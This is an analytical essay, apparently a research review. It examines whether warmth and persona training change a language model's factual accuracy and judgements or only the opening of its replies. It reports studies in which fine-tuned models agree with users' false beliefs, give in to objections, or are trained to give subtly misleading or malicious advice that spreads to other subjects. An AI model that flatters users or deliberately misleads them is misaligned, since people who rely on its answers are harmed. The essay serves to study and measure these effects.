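Researchers could measure the combined effect by giving a character-trained model a fixed plain opening, removing the trait's direction only from the tokens after it, and scoring the warmth of the continuation. If removal made no difference, the trait would have had little influence on those tokens. If the continuation became colder, they could repeat the test on the model from before trait training to see how much of the effect came from that training. They could then compare traits with refusal directly by running the same test with the refusal direction after a harmful opening.

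## Does training a trait change what a model says as well as how it says it?

Training a model to be warmer can make its answers less accurate and more agreeable, and training it on malicious or flattering replies about one subject changes the advice it gives about others. At first sight, this is evidence against traits being shallow, because if training had only added friendly phrases to the start of a reply, we would expect the later facts and judgements to stay the same.

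But later text depends on the opening. If o stands for the opening of a reply, the chance of a wrong answer is

P(wrong) = Σ P(o) × P(wrong | o)

where the sum runs over all the openings the model might write. Training can raise the error rate by making some openings more common, or by changing how the model continues from the same opening. Only a change in the continuation shows that training reached past the opening, and an error rate for whole replies doesn't distinguish the two.

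### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the main evidence on warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned five models: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

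An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes the rewriting instructions. These called for empathy, reassurance and the manner of a close friend, but ruled out greetings unless the user had given one, and discouraged fillers such as "Oh". So the researchers didn't set out to teach a stock friendly opening, but several sample replies from the trained models begin with one, such as "I totally get where you're coming from!" in response to a medical question.

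The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

| Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for plain questions. In one example, a sad user says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees.

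Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

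The most important control was to train Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Using a system prompt to make the original models warm also increased errors, but less than warmth training did and less consistently across models and tests.

### Was the warmth to blame?

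The cold control does not cover training on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the average change across the three models on the tests that both studies used.

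| Test | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

On these tests, the models lost about as much accuracy when training didn't change their tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between the long chat conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests. When they used a smaller training set that matched the tests, most of the loss disappeared, even with warm replies.

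Both studies may be right about their own models. Small models might lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while tone could matter more in larger ones. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave less room for a warm preamble than the free-text answers that Ibrahim and colleagues scored. Settling the question would require training the larger models on the conversations in their original tone.

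Tone did make a difference on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Shi and colleagues also trained models to use an adaptive tone: direct, firm, professional or warm, depending on the subject. With both training sets, all three models were more honest after adaptive training than after uniformly warm training. With the matched set, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.51 after adaptive training and 0.22 after warm. But the test has only 125 questions, and GPT-4o wrote the adaptive and warm replies separately, so they may have differed in content as well as tone.

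### Preferences and benchmark scores

Maiya and colleagues measured their character-trained models' preferences among about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". They told a model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and another model guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such replies, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, like a chess player's rating. Before training, the average rank correlation between the three models' preferences was 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings. It rose to 0.87 after training for the loving persona.

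After training, three quite different models favoured much the same manner. Training also made them favour traits opposed to the persona less, although the constitutions mainly described the behaviour the researchers wanted. But the judge saw the whole reply, so a model that set its manner in the first sentence and kept to it would get the same ranking as one with a lasting tendency.

The researchers also ran standard benchmarks for three personas: loving, flourishing (the candid one) and misaligned.

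| Test and model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| MMLU, Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

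The two benign personas had little effect on most scores. The exception is Qwen's TruthfulQA score, which fell by about 7 points with both. Since the candid persona lowered it as much as the loving one did, warmth is unlikely to be the reason.

The misaligned persona did much worse on TruthfulQA in all three models, and Llama's MMLU score fell by 13.5 points. Its constitution described giving plausible advice that would mislead people, and many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers. The model was therefore learning to give wrong answers directly, not as a side effect of adopting a sinister tone.

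These benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model writes no opening that could influence the result. Training must have changed the probabilities of the answers themselves, but the scores measure only the start of a response.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that this training changes a stable disposition, and that wrong information in the examples is not enough to explain the result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers or car maintenance. The answers were evil, sycophantic or full of made-up claims stated with confidence. A comparison set contained ordinary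 bad advice.

The models trained on evil answers expressed far more malice on other questions, but their MMLU scores barely changed, so a model can evidently keep its knowledge and still use it very differently. Sycophancy and fabrication also spread to subjects outside the training data. Training on bad advice, by contrast, lowered MMLU scores but produced almost no malice.

The comparison is biased toward the disposition account, though. The evil answers were openly malicious, and the main score counted only explicit malice or clearly unethical advice, so a model trained on those answers had more of the scored behaviour to copy. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements of internal states are correlational.

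Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then tested them in others. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, α is a constant, and β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. For unsafe advice, β depended on which of the model's layers they trained. From medicine to do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

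Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 20% of do-it-yourself questions. Further training that raises the medical rate to 84% would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 41% with the steeper slope and 32% with the shallower one. Sycophancy spread more completely. Its rate was about the same in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained.

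Every token passes through all the layers, so a layer's depth in the model is unrelated to a token's position in the response. As with refusals, a trait could spread to new subjects through changes to only the opening of the response.

How widely a trained behaviour spreads also depends on the context of the training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned odd behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under various prompt prefixes. It reports that the behaviour spread less widely when the prefix put the model in a persona far from its default.

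### Changed judgements without examples to copy

A model can become more agreeable even when its training data contain no agreement of the kind tested. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with the open model OLMo-3-7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. When a user objected to a correct factual answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time after it.

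Only 4% of the DPO examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer. The tendency to give in seems to come from the choice of models that wrote the replies. In much of the data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a small one wrote the rejected reply, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. After training on this part of the data alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

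This is strong evidence that preference training can change a judgement without explicit examples of it. Training the model simply to imitate the preferred replies had less than half the effect of DPO. But when a model gives in to an objection, it often does so in the first words of its next reply, so a changed judgement can be part of the opening.

### Candour and curiosity

There is much less evidence on candour. The closest is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which fine-tuned two Qwen models on data meant to make them more honest. However, it also reports high honesty scores after training on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers. When DeepSeek wrote the Alpaca answers instead, honesty changed little. The gain may therefore have come from imitating a less censored model rather than from learning to be candid.

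In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to induce curiosity, using questions that people in Brazil, Britain and the Philippines had asked online. This narrowed the gap between the model's questions and people's by up to 50%, and they report that inducing curiosity also helped with understanding cultural norms. That would be a change in what the model says as well as how it says it. But questions from a country also contain information about life there, so the model may have learned about the culture without becoming more curious.

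A model's curiosity could also affect the substance of a conversation by changing how the user responds. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied four sets of existing conversations in *What Makes a Question Curious?* They found that only 17% to 28% of models' questions showed curiosity, but that users tended to give more exploratory answers to those that did. Because the study was observational, the users who drew out curious questions may already have been more inclined to explore.

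### Could the opening change the verdict on its own?

Autoregressive consistency could turn a warm opening into a softer verdict, even if training changed only the opening. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a few words committing a model to what follows. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models gave a verdict in the first token more than 95% of the time, and they justified wrong verdicts with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the first token had changed the factual claims in the rest of the reply.

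In a similar example from the warmth study, someone asks who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm Mistral model begins by apologising for an earlier mix-up and telling the user "You're absolutely right", although the question as printed contains no correction. It then names John Swinney, who succeeded Alex Salmond, the leader who resigned. The agreeable opening may have led to the wrong name, or the model may have got it wrong anyway.

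Context can also change a model's verdicts without any training. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt cast it as an expert. This fits the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that a warm system prompt increases errors. A friendly opening that the model writes itself might also make it more agreeable.

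Still, a warm manner doesn't have to lead to agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours and includes an example in which a model praises the user's question and then solves a subtraction problem correctly. We would need to measure how often a warm opening softens the verdict.

In some replies, the same sentence is both the friendly opening and the softened judgement. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a public summary of the warmth study, describes what a warm model might answer when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The answer's first sentence calls coughing "an interesting response", where most models would say that the idea is a hoax.

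### Giving both models the same opening

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the original and warmth-trained models the same neutral opening, such as "Here is what the evidence says", and comparing their error rates. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the first, training only raises the share of warm openings from 10% to 90%, and both models are wrong 30% of the time after a warm opening and 10% of the time after a neutral one. In the second, the opening makes no difference, and training changes the later verdict directly.

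| Wrong answers | Training changes only the opening | Training changes only the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, own opening | 12% | 12% |
| Warm model, own opening | 28% | 28% |
| Original model, neutral opening | 10% | 12% |
| Warm model, neutral opening | 10% | 28% |
| Original model, warm opening | 30% | 12% |
| Warm model, warm opening | 30% | 28% |

The two cases look identical when the models write their own openings, as they did in the warmth study. Giving the models the same opening makes the cases easy to tell apart, because if the error rates still differ, training must have changed some prediction after the opening.

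That prediction may not be the verdict. After the neutral opening, the warm model might write a sympathetic sentence that the original would not, and that sentence might soften the verdict. A stricter test would give both models the same text up to the verdict and compare the probabilities they assign to the next word, such as "flat" or "round" after several neutral sentences ending with "The Earth is". The test should also include a model trained on the same conversations in their original tone, so that general damage from fine-tuning isn't mistaken for an effect of warmth.

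*FIGS* (2026) already provides suitable material for questions of judgement. It tests whether automated judges confuse warmth with sycophancy, using 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. The replies in each pair share a warm first sentence and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other takes the user's side. Researchers could remove these conclusions and have the original and warmth-trained models write their own. In 20 of the pairs, the user describes a personal conflict in which other readers thought the user was in the wrong, so a softened verdict should be easy to recognise.
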